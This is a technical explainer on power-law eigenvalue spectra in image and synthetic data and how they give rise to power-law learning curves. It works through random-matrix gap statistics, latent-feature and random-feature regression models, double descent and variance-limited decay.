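Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, compared real images with two kinds of random data. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a reduced greyscale version of CelebA. In all five datasets, the eigenvalues followed a power law from about rank 10 until a sudden drop, with $\alpha$ above zero and at most ½. Uncorrelated Gaussian data gave a nearly flat spectrum, which corresponds to $\alpha = -1$.

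Their second kind of random data is also Gaussian but has a power-law population spectrum. To build it, Levi and Oz start from a Toeplitz matrix, one whose entries depend only on the distance between row and column:

$$A_{ij} = \delta_{ij} + c\,|i-j|^{\alpha},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $c$ sets the strength of the second term. They take the singular values of $A$, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and use them as the population eigenvalues. For $\alpha > -1$ and many features, these are approximately

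$$\lambda_i \approx c\,\Gamma(1+\alpha)\left(\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{i}\right)^{1+\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant once $\alpha$ is fixed. Choosing $\alpha$ to match an image dataset reproduced the power-law part of its rank plot. It also reproduced the density of those eigenvalues for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which the Marchenko-Pastur law did not. The version that Levi and Oz published at the machine-learning conference ICML, *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets* (2025), has the same main findings.

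This seems to contradict the very poor density fit for raw CIFAR-10 in *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?*. The results probably differ because Levi and Oz compare only the eigenvalues between the first few and the final drop, which for Fashion-MNIST is about 380 of 784. Their Gaussian data are a good model of the middle of the spectrum, and the CIFAR-10 fit failed mainly in the tail.

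Levi and Oz also corrupted Fashion-MNIST with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, and the fitted $\alpha$ fell continuously from about ¼ to $-1$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to every population eigenvalue, which barely changes the large eigenvalues but raises the small ones to about $\sigma^2$. Suppose the clean spectrum decays with exponent 1.25 and the noise variance equals the clean eigenvalue at rank 100. The noisy spectrum then has an average decay exponent of 0.97 between ranks 10 and 100, but only 0.31 between ranks 100 and 700. The intermediate values of $\alpha$ therefore come from fitting one line to a bent curve, not from noise turning one power law into another.

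### Correlations that grow with distance

For images, $\alpha$ is positive, so the entries $c|i-j|^\alpha$ grow as the features get further apart. This is odd, because pixels that are further apart are usually less alike.

The choice follows from the Fourier argument for photographs, which in $d$ dimensions gives a spectral exponent of $1 - \eta/d$ for correlations proportional to $r^{-\eta}$. *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group* (2020) uses the same argument to get power-law eigenvalues from the decaying correlations of physical systems at a critical point. But when correlations decay with distance, $\eta$ is positive and the exponent is below 1. Getting $\alpha > 0$ requires a negative $\eta$, so correlations must grow with distance. On a line ($d = 1$), setting $\eta = -\alpha$ gives an exponent of $1+\alpha$. Levi and Oz note that correlations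 grow with distance in some one-dimensional gases of charged particles.

No dataset can have $A$ as its covariance matrix when $\alpha$ is positive and $c = 1$, because the difference between features $i$ and $j$ would have variance $2(1 - |i-j|^\alpha)$, which is negative once they are two or more places apart. Levi and Oz avoid this problem by using a diagonal population covariance made from the singular values of $A$, which drop the minus signs of its negative eigenvalues. The features of their "correlated" Gaussian data are therefore independent and differ only in variance. Rotating the data would make the features correlated without changing any eigenvalue, so the results about the spectrum still hold, but they are not evidence that correlations in images grow with distance.

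A more realistic covariance has the same exponent. Suppose the covariance falls from its maximum as $C(r) = C(0) - c\,r^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The mean squared difference between two features then grows as $r^\alpha$, which is possible. Apart from the constant wave, the Fourier transform of $-r^\alpha$ is positive and that of $r^\alpha$ is its negative, so taking absolute values makes the two spectra the same.

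The collage model of images has a covariance of this form when large objects are common. Because its objects have sharp edges, the power spectrum can't fall faster than $k^{-3}$, so $\alpha$ can be at most ½. The largest value in Levi and Oz's five datasets is also ½, but this may be a coincidence. Five datasets are few, and Karimian and colleagues measured higher exponents in 8 × 8 pixel patches, although image borders have a larger effect in patches that small.

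Their model also places the features on a line, whereas pixels form a grid. When a CIFAR-10 image becomes a list, a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 places apart. The Gaussian data can therefore match the variance along each principal direction, but not the directions themselves. Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis leaves out spatial information.

### Why the gaps between eigenvalues look alike

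Levi and Oz also measured the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. They divided each gap by the average gap in that part of the spectrum, which removes the overall decay. If eigenvalues fell at independent random positions, the scaled gap $s$ would have density $e^{-s}$, and very small gaps would be the most common. For large random symmetric matrices the density is close to

$$p(s) = \frac{\pi}{2}\, s\, e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

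which is zero at $s = 0$, as if neighbouring eigenvalues repelled each other. Another measure is the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two successive gaps. It averages 0.386 for independent positions and about 0.536 for random matrices. Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, their Gaussian imitations and uncorrelated Gaussian data all matched the random matrices on both measures.

A covariance matrix of two features shows where the repulsion comes from. If the sample variances are $a$ and $b$ and the sample covariance is $c$, the gap between the eigenvalues is

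$$\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = \sqrt{(a-b)^2 + 4c^2}.$$

A tiny gap requires both $a - b$ and $c$ to be near zero. Sampling noise makes these vary separately, so the chance of a gap below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, and the density of gaps falls to zero at $\epsilon = 0$. If $c$ were always zero, only $a - b$ would have to be small, and the density would stay above zero there.

For larger matrices, *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) compares the eigenvalues to charged particles that repel each other as they settle in a potential well. The shape of the well depends on the kind of matrix and sets the overall density of eigenvalues, while the repulsion always has the same form. Two matrices can therefore have very different spectra but the same distribution of scaled gaps between eigenvalues.

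The same reasoning should apply to natural data wherever sampling noise is larger than the gaps between population eigenvalues. In a power law, the gap at rank $i$ is about $(1+\alpha)\lambda_i/i$, and sampling noise changes gaps by about $2\lambda_i/\sqrt T$. With an exponent of $1+\alpha = 1.3$, the noise exceeds the gaps beyond roughly rank 150 for $T = 50{,}000$ images and beyond roughly rank 20 for $T = 1{,}000$.

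Levi and Oz leave open whether the repulsion between eigenvalues comes from the structure of images or from sampling. One of their tests favours sampling. The population eigenvalues of their Gaussian model did not have the random-matrix gap ratios, as expected, because successive gaps in an exact power law are nearly equal and their ratio is close to 1. A sample of 1,000 points from the same model did have them. Almost any noisy sample would have these ratios, so their presence in both images and Gaussian data is weak evidence that Gaussian data are a good substitute for images.

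Financial data show a similar combination. *Universal Correlations and Power-Law Tails in Financial Covariance Matrices* (2009) reports a power law in the overall density of eigenvalues, alongside more robust random-matrix behaviour between neighbouring eigenvalues. Images, too, differ from isotropic noise in the overall decay of their eigenvalues.

The gap ratios, the fitted $\alpha$ and the Shannon entropy of the spectrum, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the directions, all settled once there were about as many samples as features. These datasets contain far more samples than that. The entropy settled at a lower value for the strongly correlated datasets than for uncorrelated data, and at the same value for images and Gaussian data with the same $\alpha$. That agreement also comes from the overall decay, because the entropy depends only on the sizes of the eigenvalues.

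### A power law from hidden features

Levi and Oz choose the population eigenvalues directly. Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, instead puts the power law one step further back, in latent features that nobody observes. Feature $i$ of sample $t$ is

$$x_{it} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_{im}\,u_{mt} + \sigma\, r_{it}.$$

Here $u_{mt}$ is the activity of latent feature $m$ in sample $t$, $v_{im}$ is its effect on observed feature $i$, and $r_{it}$ is measurement noise of strength $\sigma$. All three are independent Gaussian numbers. $u$ and $r$ have variance 1, while $v_{im}$ has variance $m^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so each latent feature matters less than the one before.

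Fleig proposes this as a null model, a baseline for data whose only structure is a power-law hierarchy of latent variances. If a measured spectrum differs from the model's by more than chance would explain, the data must have some other structure too.

Once the observed features have variance 1 on average, the $m$-th eigenvalue near the top of the spectrum is approximately

$$\lambda_m \approx \frac{N_{\text{in}}\, m^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\gamma^2}, \qquad \gamma^2 = \sigma^2 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} m^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

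The top of the spectrum therefore has the same power law as the latent features. Fleig finds that the match holds only where these eigenvalues are well above 1, and that the power law fails at the bottom even with unlimited samples. In that limit, observing $M$ latent features through $N_{\text{in}}$ random mixtures is mathematically equivalent to observing $M$ features in $N_{\text{in}}$ samples, so the table above applies with $q = M/N_{\text{in}}$. With twice as many latent as observed features and an exponent of 1.5, the smallest eigenvalue is about a fifth of its power-law value.

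Measurement noise shrinks the top eigenvalues relative to the average and creates a floor beneath them, as in the corrupted Fashion-MNIST images.

If the latent exponent $1+\alpha$ is below 1, the power law can disappear. In simulations with 400 observed features, 800 samples and a latent exponent of 0.75, the largest eigenvalue should be about 30 with 300 latent features but only about 10 with 16,000. With an exponent of 0.3 and 16,000 latent features, the whole spectrum was close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Each observed feature is then a sum of thousands of small contributions, none with a noticeable share of the variance, and such sums behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Data from a structured source can therefore have a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum.

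With a latent exponent above 1, the first latent feature has a fixed share of the variance however many others there are, so the top of the spectrum always stands out. For an exponent of 1.5, that share is 38%. At an exponent of exactly 1, the share shrinks only logarithmically with the number of latent features and is still about 7% with a million of them.

Fleig's theory also predicts how much the top eigenvalues vary by chance. For eigenvalues far above the main body of the spectrum, the relative variance is $2/N_{\text{in}} + 2/T$, which gives a relative standard deviation of about 9% for 400 features and 800 samples. The $2/T$ term is ordinary sampling noise, and the $2/N_{\text{in}}$ term comes from the random mixing. In simulations, the top eigenvalues closely matched the predicted values, but those near the main body varied more than predicted.

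Fleig has not yet compared the model with real data, and expects most real data to have more structure than the model. The image patches that Karimian and colleagues measured are probably an example, because their spectra steepen gradually with rank, so a single latent exponent could not describe the whole range.

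## How does a power-law spectrum produce a power-law learning curve?

With $T$ samples, a linear model can learn its target along about $T$ directions. Its loss is then roughly the variance in all the other directions. In a spectrum that falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the variance beyond rank $T$ is

$$\sum_{i>T}\lambda_i \approx \frac{\lambda_1}{\alpha}\,T^{-\alpha},$$

so the loss falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. This estimate assumes that the model learns the $T$ largest directions completely and the others not at all. Random samples divide the directions more gradually, but an exact calculation gives the same exponent.

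### The threshold equation

Suppose the labels are noiseless and given by $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is a sample's coordinate along principal direction $i$ and has variance $\lambda_i$. There are more directions than samples, so many weight vectors fit the training set perfectly. Ridgeless regression returns the shortest one, which is also the solution that ridge regression approaches as its penalty on the squared weights goes to zero.

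The shortest vector is the projection of $w$ onto the $T$-dimensional space that the samples span. If the matrix $P$ performs this projection, the model's weights are $Pw$, and the diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is the fraction of $w_i$ that the model recovers on average. When $T$ and the number of directions are large, the leave-one-out argument behind the Silverstein equation gives

$$P_{ii} \approx \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

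The threshold $\kappa$ is the same for every direction. The model learns directions with variance far above $\kappa$ almost completely and those far below it hardly at all. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which determines $\kappa$:

$$T = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

The loss takes one more step. Assume that the target weights are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction. The error in the weights is $(1-P)w$. Since $1-P$ is also a projection, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and half the mean squared error is

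$$L = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(1-P_{ii}) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\kappa\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,T\kappa.$$

Maloney and colleagues derive the same formula with Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise averages over random quantities. The formula agrees closely with their simulations except when $T$ is very small, around ten samples or fewer.

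For a power-law spectrum, replace the sum by an integral and substitute $i = s\,(\lambda_1/\kappa)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$:

$$T \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{di}{1+\kappa\, i^{1+\alpha}/\lambda_1} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}\int_0^\infty\frac{ds}{1+s^{1+\alpha}}.$$

The last integral is a constant. Hence $\kappa \propto T^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss is proportional to $T\kappa \propto T^{-\alpha}$.

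With $\alpha = 0.5$, the integral is 2.42 and $\kappa = 3.76\,\lambda_1 T^{-1.5}$. Four times as much data lowers the threshold by a factor of eight, and $T\kappa$ halves. The table gives the fraction of the target that the model recovers at different ranks:

| | 1,000 samples | 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 10 | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| Rank 100 | 89% | 98.5% |
| Rank 1,000 | 21% | 68% |
| Rank 10,000 | 0.8% | 6% |
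| $T\kappa/\lambda_1$ | 0.119 | 0.059 |

With 1,000 samples, the model has learned half of the target's component at rank 413 and a little of its component at rank 10,000. This makes the loss about 1.9 times the crude estimate, but the exponent is the same.

The integral converges only when $\alpha$ is positive. At $\alpha = 0$ the loss falls only logarithmically, and the WikiText spectra come close to this case. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the learning curve is not a power law.

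### Targets that favour some directions

The calculation assumed that the target weights have the same variance in every direction, which may not hold for real tasks. For example, the science test that Li and colleagues used hardly depended on the directions with most of the variance.

To describe an uneven target, let direction $i$ contribute an amount $\lambda_i w_i^2 \propto i^{-(1+\delta)}$ to the target's variance. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) uses a power law of this kind. The evenly spread target has $\delta = \alpha$. A larger $\delta$ means the target depends more on the directions with large $\lambda_i$.

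In 2020 Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the average loss of kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly unlimited set of features. Without label noise or a ridge penalty, it is

$$L = \frac12\;\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2}{1-\frac1T\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2}.$$

The numerator adds up what the model misses on average in each direction. The denominator accounts for variation between training sets. For a power-law spectrum, the denominator tends to the constant $1/(1+\alpha)$, so it does not affect the exponent.

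Two parts of the numerator compete. Directions beyond rank $T$ contribute about $T^{-\delta}$, because the model has learned little of them. In the largest directions, the model misses a fraction of about $\kappa/\lambda_1 \propto T^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and squaring it gives $T^{-2(1+\alpha)}$. The slower decline dominates, so

$$L \propto T^{-\min(\delta,\;2(1+\alpha))}.$$

For a spectrum with $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent can be almost anything up to 3:

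| Target variance at rank $i$ | Loss | Loss left after four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-1.25}$ | $T^{-0.25}$ | 71% |
| $i^{-1.5}$ (evenly spread) | $T^{-0.5}$ | 50% |
| $i^{-3}$ | $T^{-2}$ | 6% |
| $i^{-6}$ | $T^{-3}$ | 1.6% |

Predicting the loss exponent from a measured spectrum therefore also requires measuring the target or making an assumption about it. Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart instead derived loss exponents for kernel regression from the smoothness of the functions involved and the dimension of the data.

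Label noise lowers the exponent. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the spectrum continues far beyond rank $T$, ridgeless regression has an extra loss of about $\tfrac12\alpha\sigma^2$ that more data does not remove. A ridge penalty of strength $r$ helps by making the model ignore small directions. It changes the threshold equation to

$$T = \frac{r}{\kappa} + \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

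When the first term dominates, $\kappa = r/T$, and the model learns only the first $(T/r)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ directions, up to a constant. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study this case.

The best number of directions $K$ balances two costs. Missing directions cost about $K^{-\delta}$, and fitting noise in $K$ directions costs about $\sigma^2K/T$. The balance gives $K \propto T^{1/(1+\delta)}$ and

$$L \propto T^{-\delta/(1+\delta)}.$$

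For an evenly spread target with $\alpha = 0.5$, noise lowers the loss exponent from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$. Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved in 2007 that no method can guarantee an exponent larger than $\delta/(1+\delta)$ for targets whose squared weights have a finite sum. Their theorem does not cover an evenly spread target with infinitely many directions, because its squared weights have an infinite sum.

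### Why the model needs hidden features

Plain linear regression gives a power law in the amount of data, but not the plateau set by model size that Kaplan and colleagues found in language models. The target depends on the same $N$ features that the model uses. Once the number of training samples $T$ exceeds $N$, a model trained on noiseless labels recovers the target exactly and its loss drops to zero. Enlarging the model also adds features to the target, which makes the task harder. In a simulation by Maloney and colleagues with 1,000 slightly noisy samples, the loss grew in proportion to $N$ while $N$ was much smaller than $T$.

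Their full model separates the size of the model from the difficulty of the task. As in Fleig's model, the data come from $M$ independent Gaussian latent features, here called $x_I$, with variances $\lambda_I \propto I^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The target depends on all of them, but the model receives only $N$ random mixtures $\varphi_j$ and fits a linear readout $z$ to these:

$$y = \sum_{I=1}^M w_I x_I, \qquad \varphi_j = \sum_{I=1}^M u_{jI}\,x_I, \qquad z = \sum_{j=1}^N \theta_j\,\varphi_j.$$

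The weights $w_I$ and $u_{jI}$ are random and fixed, and training changes only $\theta_j$. With $N < M$, the model cannot represent the whole target, however much data it is trained on.

The numbers of samples and features play the same role in this model. Write each latent feature as $\sqrt{\lambda_I}$ times a standard Gaussian number, and let the matrix $z_0$ hold these numbers, with one column per sample. With $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of latent eigenvalues, the table of features and its transpose are

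$$\varphi = u\,\Lambda^{1/2} z_0, \qquad \varphi^{\top} = z_0^{\top}\Lambda^{1/2}u^{\top}.$$

The entries of $u$ and $z_0$ are independent Gaussian numbers, so transposing the table only swaps $N$ and $T$. With an evenly spread target and no label noise, this swap leaves the average loss unchanged, so having too few features raises the loss exactly as much as having too few samples.

Let $n$ be the smaller of $N$ and $T$, and $m$ the larger. When both are below $M$, the ridgeless loss is

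$$L = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,\frac{n\,\kappa_n}{1-n/m}, \qquad n = \sum_{I=1}^M\frac{\lambda_I}{\lambda_I+\kappa_n}.$$

This is the earlier result with $n$ in place of $T$ and a correction in the denominator. The loss plateaus at a level proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ when data are plentiful, and to $T^{-\alpha}$ when features are plentiful.

At $N = T$ the formula diverges. The model then has just enough features to fit every sample exactly, and it does so with very large weights. This is the peak in "double descent", a pattern in which the loss of an unpenalised model falls, rises sharply around $N = T$ and falls again. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. Maloney and colleagues could not derive the loss with the best penalty, but a simple formula fitted their simulations closely:

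$$L \approx L_0\left[\left(\frac1N+\frac1T\right)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}\right].$$

For very large $M$, it is the formula of Kaplan and colleagues with equal exponents for data and model size.

### Why equal scaling is best

For a fixed product $NT$, or a fixed sum $N+T$, the quantity $1/N + 1/T$ is smallest when $N = T$. If $N = T$ initially, $\alpha = 0.5$, and $M$ is very large, doubling both $N$ and $T$ lowers the loss to 71% of its original value. Quadrupling only the data gives the same product $NT$ but lowers the loss to 79%. Without a larger model, even unlimited data would lower it only to 71%.

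Hoffmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion for language models. But the symmetry also forces the two loss exponents to be equal, so the model cannot reproduce the unequal exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The model also counts features, whereas scaling laws usually count parameters. Maloney and colleagues justify comparing the two by citing very wide networks, whose features hardly change during training and which behave like linear models with one feature per parameter. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that small departures from this limit matter less as the dataset grows, but networks whose features change substantially during training may not follow the same rule.

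### What happens beyond the latent features

The power law ends once the model has learned all the latent features. If both $N$ and $T$ exceed $M$, the features contain all the latent information and the samples determine all the target weights, so the loss is zero when there is no label noise. If only one of them exceeds $M$, the other still limits the loss.

The learning curve falls below a power law well before the number of samples reaches $M$. With $\alpha = 1$, $M = 1{,}000$ and many more than 1,000 features, the loss at 100 samples is 92% of the value that an endless power law would give. At 500 samples it is 55%, and at 900 samples it is 12%.

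With noisy labels, the loss follows a variance-limited decay instead of dropping to zero. For $T$ well above $M$, the remaining loss is about $\sigma^2M/2T$, which comes from estimating a fixed number of weights from noisy data. Because this loss declines as $1/T$ rather than $T^{-\alpha}$, it would fall faster after the scaling law ends if $\alpha$ is below 1, as in the image datasets measured so far, and more slowly if $\alpha$ is above 1.

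Maloney and colleagues suggest estimating $M$ for language by fitting the formula that includes it to the losses of language models. This would be difficult because the term with $M$ lowers the whole curve by a constant and the irreducible loss raises it by another, so a fit can determine only the difference between the two constants.

Data with a large $M$ can still appear to lie near a surface with few dimensions, as natural data are commonly thought to. The dimension $d$ can be estimated from the distance between nearest neighbours, which should shrink as $T^{-1/d}$ as samples are added. In simulations of the latent data, this distance fell as about $T^{-\alpha/12}$, regardless of $M$. At $\alpha = 1$, data with 3,000 latent features therefore had a measured dimension of only about 12. A few directions hold most of the variance and largely determine the distances between samples, but the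 target also depends on the other directions.

### How a nonlinear map lengthens the spectrum

With real data, the model starts from a limited number of inputs, such as 3,072 pixel values, and computes more features from them. A linear map cannot add useful features this way, because each new feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the covariance matrix still has at most 3,072 nonzero eigenvalues.

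Unlike a linear map, a nonlinear map can produce features that vary in more directions than its input. For example, if $x$ is a single Gaussian input with variance 1, the linear features $x$ and $-x$ have covariance eigenvalues 2 and 0, so they vary in only one direction. After a ReLU is applied to each feature, the eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0.18. The difference between the two ReLU features is $x$, and their sum is $|x|$, which no linear map of $x$ can produce.

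Maloney and colleagues applied random linear maps and random ReLU maps to 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Linear maps to more than 3,072 features only added zeros to the spectrum. ReLU maps extended the straight part of the rank plot, up to a rank equal to the number of features or the number of images, whichever was smaller.

Paquette and colleagues prove that a random nonlinear map also keeps the spectral exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem applies to Gaussian inputs with a power-law spectrum and positive $\alpha$, independent Gaussian weights, and an activation function that is a polynomial of degree $p$. The number of inputs must be at least $N$ for $p = 1$, and at least $N^{1/p+\epsilon}$ for higher degrees, where $\epsilon$ is any fixed positive number. With a probability that approaches 1 as $N$ grows, the $j$-th population eigenvalue of the features is then within constant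 factors of

$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

for ranks up to about $N/\log^{p+1}N$. From there to rank $N$, the exponent is the same but the logarithmic factors are less certain.

The logarithm comes from counting products of inputs. A quadratic activation produces products $x_a x_b$, whose variances are proportional to $(ab)^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the original spectrum, 100 eigenvalues are at least as large as $100^{-(1+\alpha)}$, while 246 pairs with $a \le b$ satisfy $ab \le 100$. The number of pairs with $ab \le X$ grows roughly as $X\log X$, so the same variance appears at a later rank and the spectrum falls a little more slowly. The spectrum is also longer because 3,072 inputs form about 4.7 million pairs.

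These logarithms matter at ranks that people can measure. For Gaussian data with exponent 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted the spectra of several quadratic and cubic maps between ranks 11 and 200 and found exponents of 1.06 to 1.17. $\alpha$ therefore drops from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. If the loss for an evenly spread target followed these values, four times as much data would lower it by 8–21% instead of 35%. For cubic maps, the theoretical form appears only far beyond rank 10,000, so the theorem poorly predicts exponents fitted at low ranks.

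The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but in numerical tests its largest eigenvalues still followed the original exponent. Real CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian data with the same covariance also gave ReLU spectra within a few percent of each other. Text is a harder case because its $\alpha$ may not be positive.

Extending the power law in the spectrum does not guarantee that the learning curve's power law will extend too. Maloney and colleagues applied a random ReLU map to inputs that were mixtures of the latent features in their synthetic data. The spectrum's power law continued beyond the input dimension, but the loss stopped falling once the number of training examples $T$ exceeded that dimension. They then trained the same kind of model to tell handwritten sevens from nines in MNIST. Its loss kept falling as a power law beyond $T = 784$, the number of pixels, up to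 the roughly 12,000 images available.

The difference comes from how the labels relate to the inputs. In the synthetic data, mixing had already destroyed part of the latent information that the labels depended on, and the ReLU could not recover it. The directions it added had variance but no useful relation to the labels. In MNIST, the pixels contain nearly all the information needed to recognise a digit, and nonlinear features make more of it available to a linear readout. One task with two digits is limited evidence that natural data generally behave this way.

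### The loss during training

The results so far describe a model at the end of training. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, calculate how the loss changes during training. Their model and target use the same Gaussian features, so none are hidden from the model. If we ignore the difference between the sample and population covariance, gradient descent shrinks the error along direction $i$ as $e^{-T\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is the training time. The exponent includes the number of samples $T$ because their training loss is a sum over samples.

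By time $t$ the model has learned the directions with $\lambda_i$ above roughly $1/(Tt)$. There are about $(Tt)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ of them, so for an evenly spread target

$$L \propto (Tt)^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Kunstner and Bach found the same exponent in training time for bigram models. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training must run eight times as long to halve the loss. Stopping training at time $t$ has much the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength $1/t$, so the exponent also matches the one for a fixed penalty.

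Training on a finite sample is slower than this because chance correlations couple the directions. Kramp and colleagues show that directions the model learns slowly delay the others. The power law in time must end once the model has learned roughly $T$ directions, because the samples contain no information about the rest.

They also add random noise to the weight updates, with a strength set by a temperature $\Theta$. The noise accumulates in the weights, so the loss first falls and then rises. The best time to stop is

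$$t^* = \frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)\,\Theta},$$

which depends on neither the number of samples nor the number of features. The loss at that time falls as $(T/\Theta)^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ when there are many features, so halving the noise helps as much as doubling the data. Simulations with 100 samples and 100 features agreed with the predicted stopping time. The predicted loss was less accurate, because even with 1,000 features the end of the spectrum noticeably bent the curves.

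## Why does structureless random data give no such learning curve?

When all the population eigenvalues are equal, the threshold equation gives a straight line instead of a power law. Take a linear model with $N$ independent features of equal variance $\lambda$, and let the labels depend on those same features. Every term in the sum is then the same, so

$$T = \frac{N\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda\left(\frac NT - 1\right)\quad\text{for } T<N.$$

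The model recovers the same fraction of the target, $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa) = T/N$, in every direction. The noiseless labels have variance $S = N\sigma_w^2\lambda$, so the loss $\tfrac12\sigma_w^2T\kappa$ equals $\tfrac12 S\,(1-T/N)$, which reaches zero at $T = N$.

Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds a second term. For ridgeless regression, Maloney and colleagues obtain

$$L = \begin{cases}\dfrac S2\left(1-\dfrac TN\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\dfrac{T}{N-T}, & T<N,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\dfrac{N}{T-N}, & T>N.\end{cases}$$

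Their simulations with $N = 2{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ match this formula closely. The table uses the same values with $S = 1$. For comparison, it gives the solution for 2,000 features with a power-law spectrum ($\alpha = 0.5$), scaled to the same $S$. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.5 on either dataset.

| Samples | Equal eigenvalues: signal | Equal eigenvalues: noise | Power law: signal | Power law: noise |
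|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.450 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.199 |
| 1,800 | 0.050 | 1.125 | 0.001 | 1.196 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |

With 200 samples, the model has removed 92% of the signal loss on the power-law data but only 10% on the structureless data. A few directions hold much of the variance in the power-law data, and a small sample is enough to learn them. In the structureless data, each direction holds 1/2,000 of the variance, so no direction matters more than another. Each new sample adds one dimension to the space the samples span and lowers the signal loss by the same amount, $S/2N$, or 0.00025 here.

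On log-log axes, the slope of $1 - T/N$ is $-T/(N-T)$. For $N = 2{,}000$, this is $-0.11$ at 200 samples, $-1$ at 1,000 and $-9$ at 1,800, so the curve looks almost flat for most of its length and then falls steeply.

Concentrating the target on a few directions doesn't change the shape of the learning curve, because the data's covariance doesn't distinguish those directions from the rest. With equal eigenvalues, the kernel regression formula gives a test loss of $\tfrac12 S\,(1-T/N)$ for any set of target weights, including weights that follow a power law.

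### The peak at T = N

The noise term has the double-descent peak at $T = N$. For $T > N$, the error in the fitted weights along a sample principal direction with eigenvalue $\hat\lambda_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(T\hat\lambda_i)$. Half the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the population variance $\lambda$, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac NT\left\langle\frac{\lambda}{\hat\lambda}\right\rangle = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac NT\,\frac{1}{1-N/T},$$

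where the average over the Marchenko-Pastur law is $1/(1-N/T)$. This average is 2 when there are twice as many samples as features, and 11 when there are only 10% more. *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* likewise attributes the peak to the many small sample eigenvalues near $T = N$.

The power-law dataset has nearly the same peak as the random data, and above $T = N$ their losses are identical. Weights along low-variance directions are noisier but matter less to the predictions, and the two effects cancel exactly. A peak in a learning curve therefore does not show whether the data have structure.

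Below $T = N$, extra data can make the model worse. In the example with equal eigenvalues, the total loss falls to 0.375 at 1,000 samples, then rises, and does not return to that level until about 2,670 samples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) isolates this effect in regression on isotropic Gaussian data.

As in the random feature model, the right ridge penalty removes the rise. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, for isotropic Gaussian data and the best penalty at each sample size, more samples never raise the expected loss. In the example, the best penalty gives losses of 0.461, 0.320, 0.215, 0.088 and 0.013 at the five sample sizes in the table. The loss now falls at every step, but it does not follow a power law, because the fivefold increase from 200 to 1,000 samples divides it by 1.4, while the fivefold increase from 4,000 to 20,000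 divides it by 6.5.

### Variance-limited decay

When $T$ is far above $N$, the remaining loss has the same form as in the random feature model beyond its latent features:

$$L \approx \frac{\sigma^2 N}{2T}.$$

This is a power law with a loss exponent of 1, so structureless data can produce a power law. The exponent approaches 1 from above, with a local slope of $-2$ at 4,000 samples and $-1.1$ at 20,000.

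The same decay appears in much more complicated models. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call it variance-limited in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. When the model size stays fixed and the dataset grows, the training loss fluctuates around its infinite-data value with a variance proportional to $1/T$. If training responds smoothly to these fluctuations, the test loss approaches its limit at the same rate. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 in deep networks on standard image datasets, regardless of architecture or dataset. Since natural images also give this exponent, it contains no information about the spectrum.

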